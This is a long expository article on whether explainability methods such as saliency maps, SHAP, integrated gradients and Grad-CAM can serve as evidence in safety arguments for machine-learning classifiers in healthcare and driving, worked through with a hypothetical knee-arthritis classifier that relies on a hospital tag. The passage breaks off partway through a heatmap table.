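# Explainability methods as evidence in safety arguments for machine learning

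## Safety arguments, learned models and the explanations offered for them

A safety argument, or safety case, is a structured set of claims, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer writes it, and an assessor, who may be a person or a body, reads it and judges whether it holds before the system goes into service. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes the safety case as the accepted end point of safety work in many fields, including healthcare.

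Some of these systems now contain a learned model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The safety argument for such a component has to show, among other things, that the model's outputs depend on appropriate features of its input. An explanation method produces a human-readable account of what a learned model does or why it gave an output. Researchers, chiefly in medicine and driving, have proposed using these accounts as evidence. Critics reply that the accounts are often wrong about what the model does.

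### How a safety argument fits together

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the elements. A goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. An engineer may add a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, to describe the reasoning between a goal and the smaller goals beneath it. A context fixes the scope of a goal or strategy, such as which patients, roads or software version it covers.

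Lines with solid arrowheads run from each element to whatever supports it. A strategy can lead only to goals, never straight to a solution, so every item of evidence hangs from a claim. Take an imaginary classifier that looks for arthritis in knee radiographs. Four nodes make a small argument about it:

- G1, a goal: "The knee classifier is acceptably safe for flagging arthritis for a radiologist to confirm."
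- S1, a strategy: "Argument over each way in which the classifier could mislead the radiologist."
- G2, a goal: "The classifier bases its output on the knee joint."
- Sn1, a solution: "Heatmaps for the test radiographs."

The arrows run from G1 to S1, from S1 to G2 and from G2 to Sn1. A context attached to G1, such as "adult patients at the two hospitals that supplied the training images", would apply to everything below G1.

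Anyone who draws this diagram asserts that G2 is enough to establish G1 and that the heatmaps are enough to establish G2, but the diagram proves neither. A classifier could base its grade on the joint and still grade it badly, so a full argument would add goals under S1 on accuracy, data quality and how the radiologist works with the result. The step from G2 to the heatmaps is harder to judge. Under the standard, a solution only points to an item of evidence and makes no claim itself, so someone has to argue that the heatmaps establish G2. SCSC states that the notation documents an argument without establishing its truth, and recommends that reviewers challenge the argument as well as read it.

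In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use Claims-Arguments-Evidence, an alternative notation to GSN. They describe structured arguments of this general kind as the emerging consensus for systems with learned components.

### The missing specification

An assessor can check conventional software against its specifications. Engineers write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and verify each stage against its specification. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, is based on this process. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines what happens to the process when a learned model replaces conventional code.

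Salay and colleagues found that the first problem is the specification, because the standard assumes that a component's behaviour is completely specified. A team can require a component to identify pedestrians and trace that requirement to the hazard of hitting one, but it cannot write down a rule for deciding whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. They suggest that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", since rules only partly capture a human category such as "pedestrian" and examples have to supply the rest. A partial specification is still possible. For example, if every pedestrian is under nine feet tall, a simple check can reject taller detections.

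In practice the training set stands in for a specification, but it is a poor substitute. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, whereas a training set covers only the inputs that were collected. Training cannot serve as verification either, because a trained model agrees with its training set more or less by construction. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes machine learning as a shift from deduction to induction, in which an algorithm derives from data the rules that programmers used to write. The specification therefore has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

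Medicine has the same difficulty with "tumour" or "arthritis". Developers of medical systems commonly take human performance as the gold standard, but Jia and colleagues note that this standard is unsteady because clinicians differ from one another, individual clinicians vary over time, and clinicians may disagree about the best treatment.

A developer can instead offer test accuracy, the share of held-back examples on which the model's output matches the label. Every safety argument needs it, but it is an estimate from a finite sample, and dangerous cases are often rare and under-represented in that sample. Test accuracy also doesn't show why the outputs match the labels, since two classifiers can have the same accuracy while relying on quite different things in the image.

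### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the data but has no proper connection with the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypothetical scenario to motivate its experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts. An engineer receives a trained network that detects knee arthritis and is ready for deployment in a hospital. She does not know that its output depends on a hospital tag in the radiographs. The tag is statistically a good predictor, so the data alone do not show that it is spurious. Adebayo and colleagues say that judging a signal spurious takes domain expertise.

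A hypothetical example shows how such a model can pass testing. Suppose an orthopaedic hospital prints a tag on its images and a general clinic does not. Of 1,000 patients at the hospital, 800 have arthritis, and of 1,000 at the clinic, 100 do. A classifier that used only the tag would be right about 800 patients at the hospital and 900 at the clinic, or 85% overall. If the developer held back a random fifth of the images as a test set, the classifier would score about 85% on those too, because they would carry the same tags in the same proportions. But it would flag 200 healthy patients at the hospital and miss every arthritic patient at the clinic. At a third hospital that prints no tag, it would find no arthritis.

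In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

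| What they scored | Test images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by hospital alone | Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.861 |
| Network trained on both sites | Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| The same network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| The same network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| The same network | Indiana, an outside hospital system | 0.815 |

The two single-site rows show that the network was much weaker within either hospital than its pooled score of 0.931 suggests, so much of that score probably came from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network could do that for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The Indiana figure is less certain than it looks, because only 39 images there were labelled as pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the sites. Their follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence. When they sampled the training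 data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network performed similarly on images from those hospitals and from Indiana. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score on images from those hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, cites models that used chest drains as a proxy for pneumothorax, the collapsed lung that the drains treat. It also cites a hip-fracture dataset in which the scanner's identity predicted the label perfectly. In *RoentMod*, also from 2026, researchers added a single synthetic finding to normal chest X-rays, and existing models raised their predictions for other findings as well. This is consistent with the models relying on associations between diseases, although the test depends on how realistic the edited images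 are.

### The explanations on offer

An accuracy figure will not show that the model depends on the tag, so developers use methods intended to reveal some of what it depends on. Three families of these methods appear repeatedly in safety work.

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image, in which the colour of each region shows how much weight the method assigns it in the model's output. It is one form of feature attribution, which scores every input feature, whether the input is a radiograph or a table of blood results.

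Concept analysis starts from a property a person has named, such as "leg" or "lesion", and tests whether the network encodes it and whether it affects the output. For the knee classifier, a radiologist might name joint-space narrowing or the tag.

A surrogate is a simple, readable model, such as a short decision tree, fitted to imitate a complex one. The developer reads the surrogate to infer how the complex model behaves.

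Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation, such as a heatmap of one patient's knee, concerns a single prediction. A global explanation, such as a decision tree that imitates the classifier over all its images, concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. A thousand heatmaps are still local explanations, so using them to support a claim about all future patients requires a further argument that those thousand were representative.

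Developers usually use all three families to produce post hoc explanations, which explain an existing model that is not itself readable. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, whose calculation the reader can follow. Jia and colleagues prefer such a model wherever it performs about as well as an opaque one, but caution that even these models become hard to follow when the inputs are too many or too varied for a person to grasp.

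### Plausibility, fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose the engineer computes a saliency map for an image of an arthritic knee, and the map highlights the joint. A radiologist approves because she would have looked there too. The map has high plausibility, which is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a human expert.

The map can still be wrong about the classifier. If erasing the tag reverses the output and blurring the joint changes nothing, then the output depends on the tag, and the map lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually uses. She judged the map by what she knows about knees, so she would have approved it whatever the network was doing. A map that highlighted the tag would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would show an assessor what they need to know, that the classifier relies on the tag.

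Fidelity is how often or how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it imitates. Suppose that, in the invented hospitals above, a decision tree uses only the width of the joint space and diagnoses every patient correctly. It would agree with the tag-reading classifier on 85% of images, even though the two share no features. A developer who read the tree would learn a rule about joints that the classifier does not follow.

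The meanings of these terms vary across the literature. Jia and colleagues use "fidelity" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model, while *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) uses it for whether an explanation's content is correct. Both uses are closer to faithfulness as defined here, so an assessor who sees "high fidelity" in a file has to ask what the developer measured.

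### When an explanation counts as evidence

Explanations are beginning to appear in formal safety work. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a specification for AI in road vehicles, treats explainability as a safety-related property. For the British health service, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes recording explanation outputs in the hazard log and the clinical safety case, and monitoring them for drift after deployment. The proposal is not NHS policy.

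Priyadershi and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA doubt that the usual explainability methods produce the right type of output for a safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a chain of cause and effect from a triggering condition to an error, but SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, returns a ranked list of features, and a better fit would not change that. The researchers' conclusion depends on a strict reading of "causal" in the standards, and they acknowledge that other readings would not favour any method so strongly. They also acknowledge that an output of the right type may have the wrong content, the same problem as the knee radiologist's.

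Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in assurance but not sufficient in themselves. Adebayo and colleagues found the post hoc methods they tested ineffective when the user did not already know which shortcut to look for. Both can be right, since a method may help to confirm a suspicion but be useless for raising one. This leaves the question of when an explanation counts as evidence for a safety claim. The small argument about the knee classifier depends on the arrow from G2 to Sn1. Before accepting that the output depends on the joint, an assessor would need to know what must be true of those heatmaps and who must have checked it.

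## Choosing the claim that an explanation is to support

The goal G2 in the knee example, "The classifier bases its output on the knee joint", is too vague to test. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. To meet that description, G2 would have to say which radiographs it covers and whether the classifier may also use anything besides the joint. As it stands it could mean any of five things, given here roughly from weakest to strongest:

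- One image: "The output for this radiograph depended on the joint."
- Ability: "The classifier can use the joint to recognise arthritis."
- Most images: "The classifier uses the joint on most radiographs."
- No shortcut: "The classifier uses no improper feature, such as the hospital tag."
- In service: "After deployment the classifier will go on using the joint and no improper feature."

### What evidence each claim needs

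The claim about one image needs an intervention test, which changes one feature of the input and measures how the model's output changes. The developer blurs the joint and checks whether the arthritis score changes. She then blurs a patch of the same size elsewhere for comparison, because any blur might affect the classifier. A heatmap can replace this test only if someone has shown that the heatmap method is faithful for this classifier. Even then, the claim doesn't rule out that the score also depends on the tag.

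A few good examples can establish the ability claim. Suppose the developer takes 20 pairs of untagged radiographs, the two images in each pair differing only in the joint, and the classifier gives the arthritic knee the higher score every time. Guessing would produce that result about once in a million tries. So the classifier can use the joint, but it might ignore the joint when a tag is an easier clue.

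To claim that the model relies on the joint in most images, the developer has to test a sample and count the images in which it does. If she draws 300 radiographs at random and the intervention test shows this reliance in 285 of them, the estimate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. The estimate applies only to the population she sampled.

The no-shortcut claim is harder to support because it covers every input and every improper feature. It is false if adding a tag to even one healthy patient's radiograph makes the classifier report arthritis, and no number of examples without such a failure can prove it true. If 300 random radiographs show no reliance on the tag, the classifier could still rely on it in up to 1% of such images (with 95% confidence), or 500 a year at a hospital that takes 50,000. Those tests also would not reveal reliance on a feature that nobody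 thought to vary, such as the scanner's contrast setting.

Heatmaps can also miss a shortcut that the model has learned. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, demonstrates this with a classifier for cats and automobiles. Every automobile in its training set had a small white square in the top-left corner. The classifier scored 98.0% on the marked test set and only 63.0% on clean images, so it clearly relied on the square. On marked images, both heatmap methods tested found the square almost every time, but the experimenters already knew where to look. On clean images, a basic saliency map had its peak in that corner only 56% of the time, compared with 92% for Grad-CAM, which draws a coarser heatmap from the network's internal layers. A developer could fill a report with basic maps from the other 44% of clean images, and none would have its peak in that corner.

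It is usually better to replace the no-shortcut claim with a narrower one that a test can support, such as "Adding or removing the hospital tag changes the classification of fewer than 1% of radiographs from these two hospitals." The argument also has to describe how the developer searched for other shortcuts and acknowledge that the search may have missed some.

Evidence gathered before deployment is never enough to support the in-service claim, because it describes one version of the classifier on past patients, and a new scanner or a retrained model could make it out of date. Burton writes in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* that a perfect assurance argument is never possible at design time, so developers need to monitor performance in the field. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and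 colleagues propose monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and internal workings as well as the environment, and requiring evidence that each update introduces no hazardous errors.

More recent work builds this into the argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) is motivated by the need to revise confidence in an argument while the system operates. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes pipelines in which monitoring can trigger new assurance evidence and a new safety evaluation. For the knee classifier, the developer would repeat the intervention tests on recent radiographs at fixed intervals and after every update.

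### Ward and Habli's argument pattern

After choosing a claim, the developer still has to argue that the explanation is fit to support it. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template for that argument in GSN.

The top goal is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The developer defines three terms in this claim. "Model" may mean a single network or the whole system. "Interpretable" may mean transparent, so that a person can follow how the model works, or explainable through a local or global post hoc method. "Context" means the setting, the time and the audience. A strategy then divides the top goal into three subgoals: the right method, the right context and the right format.

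To meet the method goal, the method has to provide the type of interpretability claimed in the top goal, so local heatmaps alone cannot support a global claim. It also has to be "suitably faithful" to the model's process. Ward and Habli ask for a desired level of fidelity in the given context but set no threshold, so the developer has to choose and defend one.

Citing earlier work, Ward and Habli warn that post hoc explanations can mislead people even when their fidelity is high. These explanations do not capture causes, several very different ones may fit the model equally well, and a slight difference in the input can change them considerably. Ward and Habli therefore assess faithfulness separately from whether an explanation satisfies its readers. In their pattern, a radiologist's approval of a heatmap would count towards the format goal.

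The context goal divides into time, setting and audience. A diagnostic system may have to explain each prediction immediately, while an autonomous vehicle may need to explain its predictions only after an incident. The explanation has to be available where the audience works, since a doctor can't use one that only the engineers can produce. It also has to reach the right people, who may be users, developers or policy makers. The format goal is to present the explanation in a way that this audience can understand and finds relevant.

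All of these goals concern the explanation, and none covers whether the model uses the proper features. Suppose the knee classifier were a single readable rule that reported arthritis whenever it found a tag. The rule would be completely transparent, so a developer could satisfy the whole pattern even though the classifier was unsafe. Ward and Habli intend the pattern as one part of a wider assurance case, and they leave a more concrete link between safety properties and interpretability needs to future work. In the knee argument, their top goal could justify trusting the heatmaps as an account of the classifier, but the developer would need a separate goal for what the heatmaps show.

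### The retinal-scan example

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease from eye scans. One network turns the scan into a segmentation map, a picture that marks the different tissues and that clinicians can read. A second network uses the map to produce a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels.

The interpretability claim in this case is that the system's logic is transparent to retinal clinicians, in the clinic, alongside each diagnosis. To support the method goal, Ward and Habli point out that the system follows the normal clinical process, in which clinicians map the tissue before they diagnose. They consider the explanation faithful by definition, because it is the system's logic itself. They acknowledge that nobody has interpreted either network.

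This design provides stronger evidence than a heatmap in one respect. The diagnosis network receives only the segmentation map, so an assessor knows that every patient's diagnosis depends on that map alone. A label in the margin of a scan could affect the diagnosis only if the segmentation network carried some trace of it into the map. A clinician can also compare the map with the scan and notice a badly drawn boundary.

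Much about the system remains unassured. The map does not show how the segmentation network produced it, and that network might work well on one make of scanner and badly on another. The diagnosis network could also misuse a correct map, for example by responding to a quirk at the map's edge that is common in one clinic's urgent cases and giving little weight to the diseased tissue. The system follows the same order of steps as clinical practice, but this does not establish that it weighs the tissues as a clinician would.

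The example also assumes that clinicians will use the map well. The only evidence in its diagram is the map and the system structure, with no results from clinicians who used them. A developer could fill these gaps by comparing the maps with expert drawings for each type of scanner, and by editing one tissue at a time to see whether the diagnosis changes as it should. The developer could also give clinicians deliberately faulty maps and count how many they detect.

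### Who needs the explanation

The pattern leaves the developer to decide which explanation suits which audience. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) helps with that choice by matching purposes and types of explanation to six audiences. The six purposes it identifies are clarity, compliance, confidence, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement.

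| Audience | Main purposes | Timing | Explanation of the model | Explanation of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Global | Not applicable |
| Service provider deploying it | Confidence, compliance, improvement | Before deployment | Global | Not applicable |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Global | Local |
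| End user, such as a driver | Challenge, consent and control | With the decision | Not applicable | Local |
| Person affected, such as a patient | Challenge | With the decision | Not applicable | Local |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident | Global | Local |

The assessor of a safety argument has much the same task as the regulator, and so needs a global explanation before deployment. A heatmap of one patient's knee is better suited to the radiologist treating that patient. For the regulator, McDermid and colleagues suggest interpretable models, adversarial examples (small deliberate changes to an input that cause an error) and influential instances (the training examples that most affected the model), but not saliency maps. This matching is only a starting point, because they drew the purposes from their experience with developers, industry and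 regulators, describe the table as illustrative, and would like further empirical study.

They also point out that explanation methods do not provide the normative reasons that would justify a decision. A feature ranking might show that a model for weaning patients from ventilators gives weight to gender, but it cannot show whether the model should. The developers have to justify that. The word "improper" in the no-shortcut claim therefore needs separate support from domain experts.

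### Explanations among other safety evidence

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes where explanations fit in a safety argument. It begins with a contract requiring the system's output to satisfy a set of guarantees for every input that satisfies a set of assumptions. For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions might cover lighting and distance, and the guarantees might limit the number of consecutive images in which the detector misses a pedestrian.

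Nobody can check every possible input, so the developer measures a failure rate, λ:

λ = (tested inputs that meet the assumptions but break a guarantee) ÷ (tested inputs that meet the assumptions)

The system passes if 1 − λ exceeds an acceptance criterion. This treats all inputs as equally likely, and the true distribution of road scenes is unknown, so λ is only an approximation. Burton therefore combines four categories of evidence:

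- Direct measurement of the failure rate, for example with representative tests.
- Evaluation of insufficiencies, the weaknesses in the model that could lead to failures, such as poor robustness to sensor noise.
- Operation-time measures, such as checking the camera's detections against radar.
- Design-time measures, such as better criteria for selecting training data.

Burton places explanations in the evaluation of insufficiencies, under "introspective measures". He cautions that such measures may not directly capture the properties that lead to errors, although they can increase confidence in other analyses. His example is using heatmaps to investigate why a model failed on particular inputs.

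Burton's framework also requires each item of evidence about the model to meet a validation target, a value that the developer can compare with a test result. A heatmap by itself has no such value, but the developer could set one for the share of radiographs that keep the same classification when the tag is erased. Burton also requires an argument that the method measures the property accurately and that the property is related to safety-relevant failures. For the tag, the developer would have to show that the test detects reliance on it and that this reliance leads to wrong diagnoses.

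In an earlier paper, *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) gave explanations a more prominent place. They listed the explainability of the learned function as a separate source of evidence, alongside training-data coverage, uncertainty estimates, black-box testing and run-time measures. They reasoned that engineers need some other view of a neural network's internal behaviour because they cannot readily apply code review and similar techniques to it. They proposed using saliency maps to check manually whether results are plausible and to search for the causes of failed tests. The plausibility check has the same weakness as the radiologist's approval of the knee heatmap. Burton returns to the search for causes in his 2022 paper, as his example of what heatmaps are good for.

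### Debugging and evidence

Explanations have a better record in debugging, the search for the cause of a failed test. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) notes that developers have successfully used saliency maps to find "Clever Hans" problems, in which a model relies on shortcuts, although researchers still disagree about how to judge the quality of the maps. The name comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from people.

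An unproven method can be useful in debugging because the developer checks what it finds. If a saliency map highlights a tag in the image, she erases the tag and runs the classifier again, and a false alarm wastes only an hour. An assessor who accepts a clean map as evidence that the classifier uses no shortcut has no highlighted feature to test, and a shortcut that the map missed can later harm patients.

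*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) requires more than this even in debugging, where it says a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit inside the model, predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. It also reports the view that heatmaps are often descriptive aids rather than testable claims about a model's mechanism. For example, "The map concentrates on the joint" only describes the heatmap, while "Erasing the tag will change fewer than 1% of classifications" is a prediction that a test could show to be false.

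Certification specialists had raised a similar concern in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The paper accepted that explanations could give a certification authority confidence, but found that the field still lacked concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation is correct.

Using the same heatmaps for both purposes also makes them weak evidence about other images. If the developer inspects a set of maps, removes the tags, retrains the classifier and repeats the process until the maps look right, she has selected a classifier partly because it produces good maps on those images. Picardi and colleagues guard against the same problem in performance testing by having an assurance team collect separate verification data, including difficult and rare cases, and withhold it from the developers until the final model is ready.

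Explanation tests can follow the same rule. The assurance team would choose the claim, the method and the pass mark before anyone ran the final classifier on the withheld radiographs, and would run the test themselves. Picardi and colleagues want developers to keep a development log that records each change to the training process and the reason for it. The earlier heatmaps would go into that log as evidence that the team had found the tag and acted on it.

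## Producing evidence with saliency maps and feature scores

A pass mark for the withheld radiographs has to be a number, so it can't be applied directly to a heatmap. Methods calculate the scores behind the heatmap's colours differently, and the choice of method can determine whether a hospital tag gets a high score or none.

### The gradient

Write f(x) for the classifier's arthritis score on radiograph x, and xᵢ for the brightness of pixel i. The simplest attribution is the gradient:

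Rᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient for pixel i is the rate at which the arthritis score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, xᵢ. In a linear model, that product is exactly what the pixel adds to the output.

Neural networks are not linear, and their outputs can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

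f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 it is flat, so the gradient and the gradient times the input are both 0. Both methods therefore attribute none of the output to x, even though it is the only input. Similarly, when a classifier's confidence in arthritis is already near its maximum, the saliency map may be almost blank over the feature that produced that confidence.

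The gradient can also jump. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). The gradient times the input is 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, although the output rises by only 0.1 between them. Two nearly identical radiographs could therefore produce quite different maps.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

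Sundararajan and colleagues get past the flat region by comparing the input with a baseline x′, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal, such as a black image. They move in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulate the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

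In the earlier example at x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore ½ and the score is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1, so the input gets full credit. If the baseline is 1 instead, the path runs from 1 to 2, where the function is flat, so the score is (2 − 1) × 0 = 0.

The two calculations differ only in their baseline. Both answers are correct, because moving from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, while moving from 1 to 2 doesn't raise it.

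The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever a pixel matches the baseline, so that pixel scores zero whatever the network does with it. If the hospital prints its tag on the radiograph in white and the developer chooses a white baseline, the letters score zero. With a black baseline, the letters can score highly, but black areas of the image score zero. A black baseline would therefore be a poor choice for pneumothorax, where the escaped air looks dark.

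Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that developers ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They add that it may be best to use several baselines, and for DNA sequences they average the scores over shuffled copies of each sequence. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that the averaged scores account for the difference between the model's output and its mean output over all the baselines. The developer still has to choose which baselines to average over.

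The baseline is therefore an assumption that the developer has to state in the safety argument. In GSN, a context attached to the goal could read, "Attributions are relative to a black image." The developer should also repeat the analysis with at least one other reasonable baseline and report whether the conclusion still holds.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). This check can detect a bad approximation but not a bad baseline, since the white-baseline map above would also pass.

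### DeepLIFT and other propagation methods

Propagation methods start from the output and divide the credit among the units of each layer in turn until they reach the pixels. DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, compares the value of every unit on the input with its value on a reference input, which plays the part of the baseline. For each step in the network it calculates a multiplier:

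m = contribution to the change in the step's output ÷ change in the step's input

For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinear step, such as max(0, h), the method's "Rescale" rule divides the change in the step's output by the change in its input. The method then multiplies the multipliers along each path from a pixel to the network's output, as in the chain rule, and adds the products across paths.

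The example function breaks into three steps. With a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the calculation is:

| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Change | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | +2 | |
| h = 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| r = max(0, h) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| f = 1 − r | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

The product of the multipliers is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x gives a score of 1. With a reference of 1, r is 0 at both the reference and the input, so its multiplier is 0 and the score is 0. In this example, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same scores and depend on the baseline in the same way.

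Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older method of this type. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes it as equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference value of every unit fixed at zero. A developer who uses LRP therefore implicitly accepts zero as the baseline.

DeepLIFT is fast because it needs only one backward pass, but its scores depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that produce identical outputs for every input but have different DeepLIFT and LRP scores. Two such networks are equally safe, yet one could meet an attribution threshold that the other fails.

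Methods with a baseline reveal contributions that a simple intervention test can miss. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so a developer who removes them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give each input half the credit.

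Suppose the two inputs are a diseased joint and a hospital tag. Erasing the tag from images of arthritic knees would leave the output unchanged, so the developer might report that the classifier ignores the tag. She would find the fault if she also added the tag to images of healthy knees.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. For a model, the players are the features and the payout is the output. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee built on them, scores feature i as follows:

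φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula gives the average change in expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP scores are the only ones with all three of these properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. This result is often a reason for preferring SHAP, but it holds only for a given way of handling missing features, which the developer has to choose.

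The choice matters a good deal. Take the tag-reading classifier again, and let it output 1 if it finds a tag and 0 otherwise. At the two invented hospitals, half of all the radiographs carry a tag. Consider an arthritic patient whose radiograph has one:

| What is known | Expected output, using the real data | Expected output, treating joint and tag as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
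| The joint | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| The tag | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The figure is 0.89 because 800 of the 900 arthritic patients have a tag. With the real data, revealing the joint first adds 0.39 and revealing it second adds nothing, so the joint scores about 0.19 and the tag about 0.31. The joint therefore gets 39% of the credit even though the classifier never uses it.

If the developer treats the features as independent, which Lundberg and Lee offer as a simplifying assumption, the joint scores 0 and the tag 0.5. These scores are correct for this classifier, but the calculation pairs joints and tags at random. With a real network, some of those pairs could be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations can distort the scores. If a file reports only "SHAP values", the assessor cannot tell which calculation the developer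 used.

Two respectable methods can give different results even with the same baseline. Suppose a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs move from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values divide it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

Exact Shapley values are practical to compute for a short table of blood results but not for an image, because the number of feature sets doubles with every feature added. Developers therefore group pixels into patches and estimate the scores from a sample of the feature sets. They should also record which patches they used.

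### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate the heatmap in two steps:

αₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Here y is the score for the class, Aₖ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its weight. The first step finds how much the class score rises, on average, as the values in Aₖ increase. The second adds the weighted maps and discards the negative values, so the heatmap leaves out evidence against the class.

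In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software then stretches over the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A small tag could fail to show up on the map or cause it to highlight a whole corner. The scores also don't add up to the output, so there is no check equivalent to completeness.

### Turning heatmaps into a measurement

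To measure a stack of heatmaps, the developer needs a mask for each image, an outline of the region that ought to matter. For the knee classifier a radiologist would draw it around the joint. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, define two measures that use such a mask:

mass accuracy = attribution inside the mask ÷ attribution in the whole image

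rank accuracy = number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask ÷ K

K is the number of pixels in the mask. A third measure, the pointing game, counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the mask. Its score for a set of images is hits ÷ (hits + misses).

Here is a heatmap of 16 cells whose scores add up to 100. The four bold cells cover the joint, and the tag is in the top right corner.

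| Left | Centre left | Centre right | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 3 | **16** | **14** | 2 |
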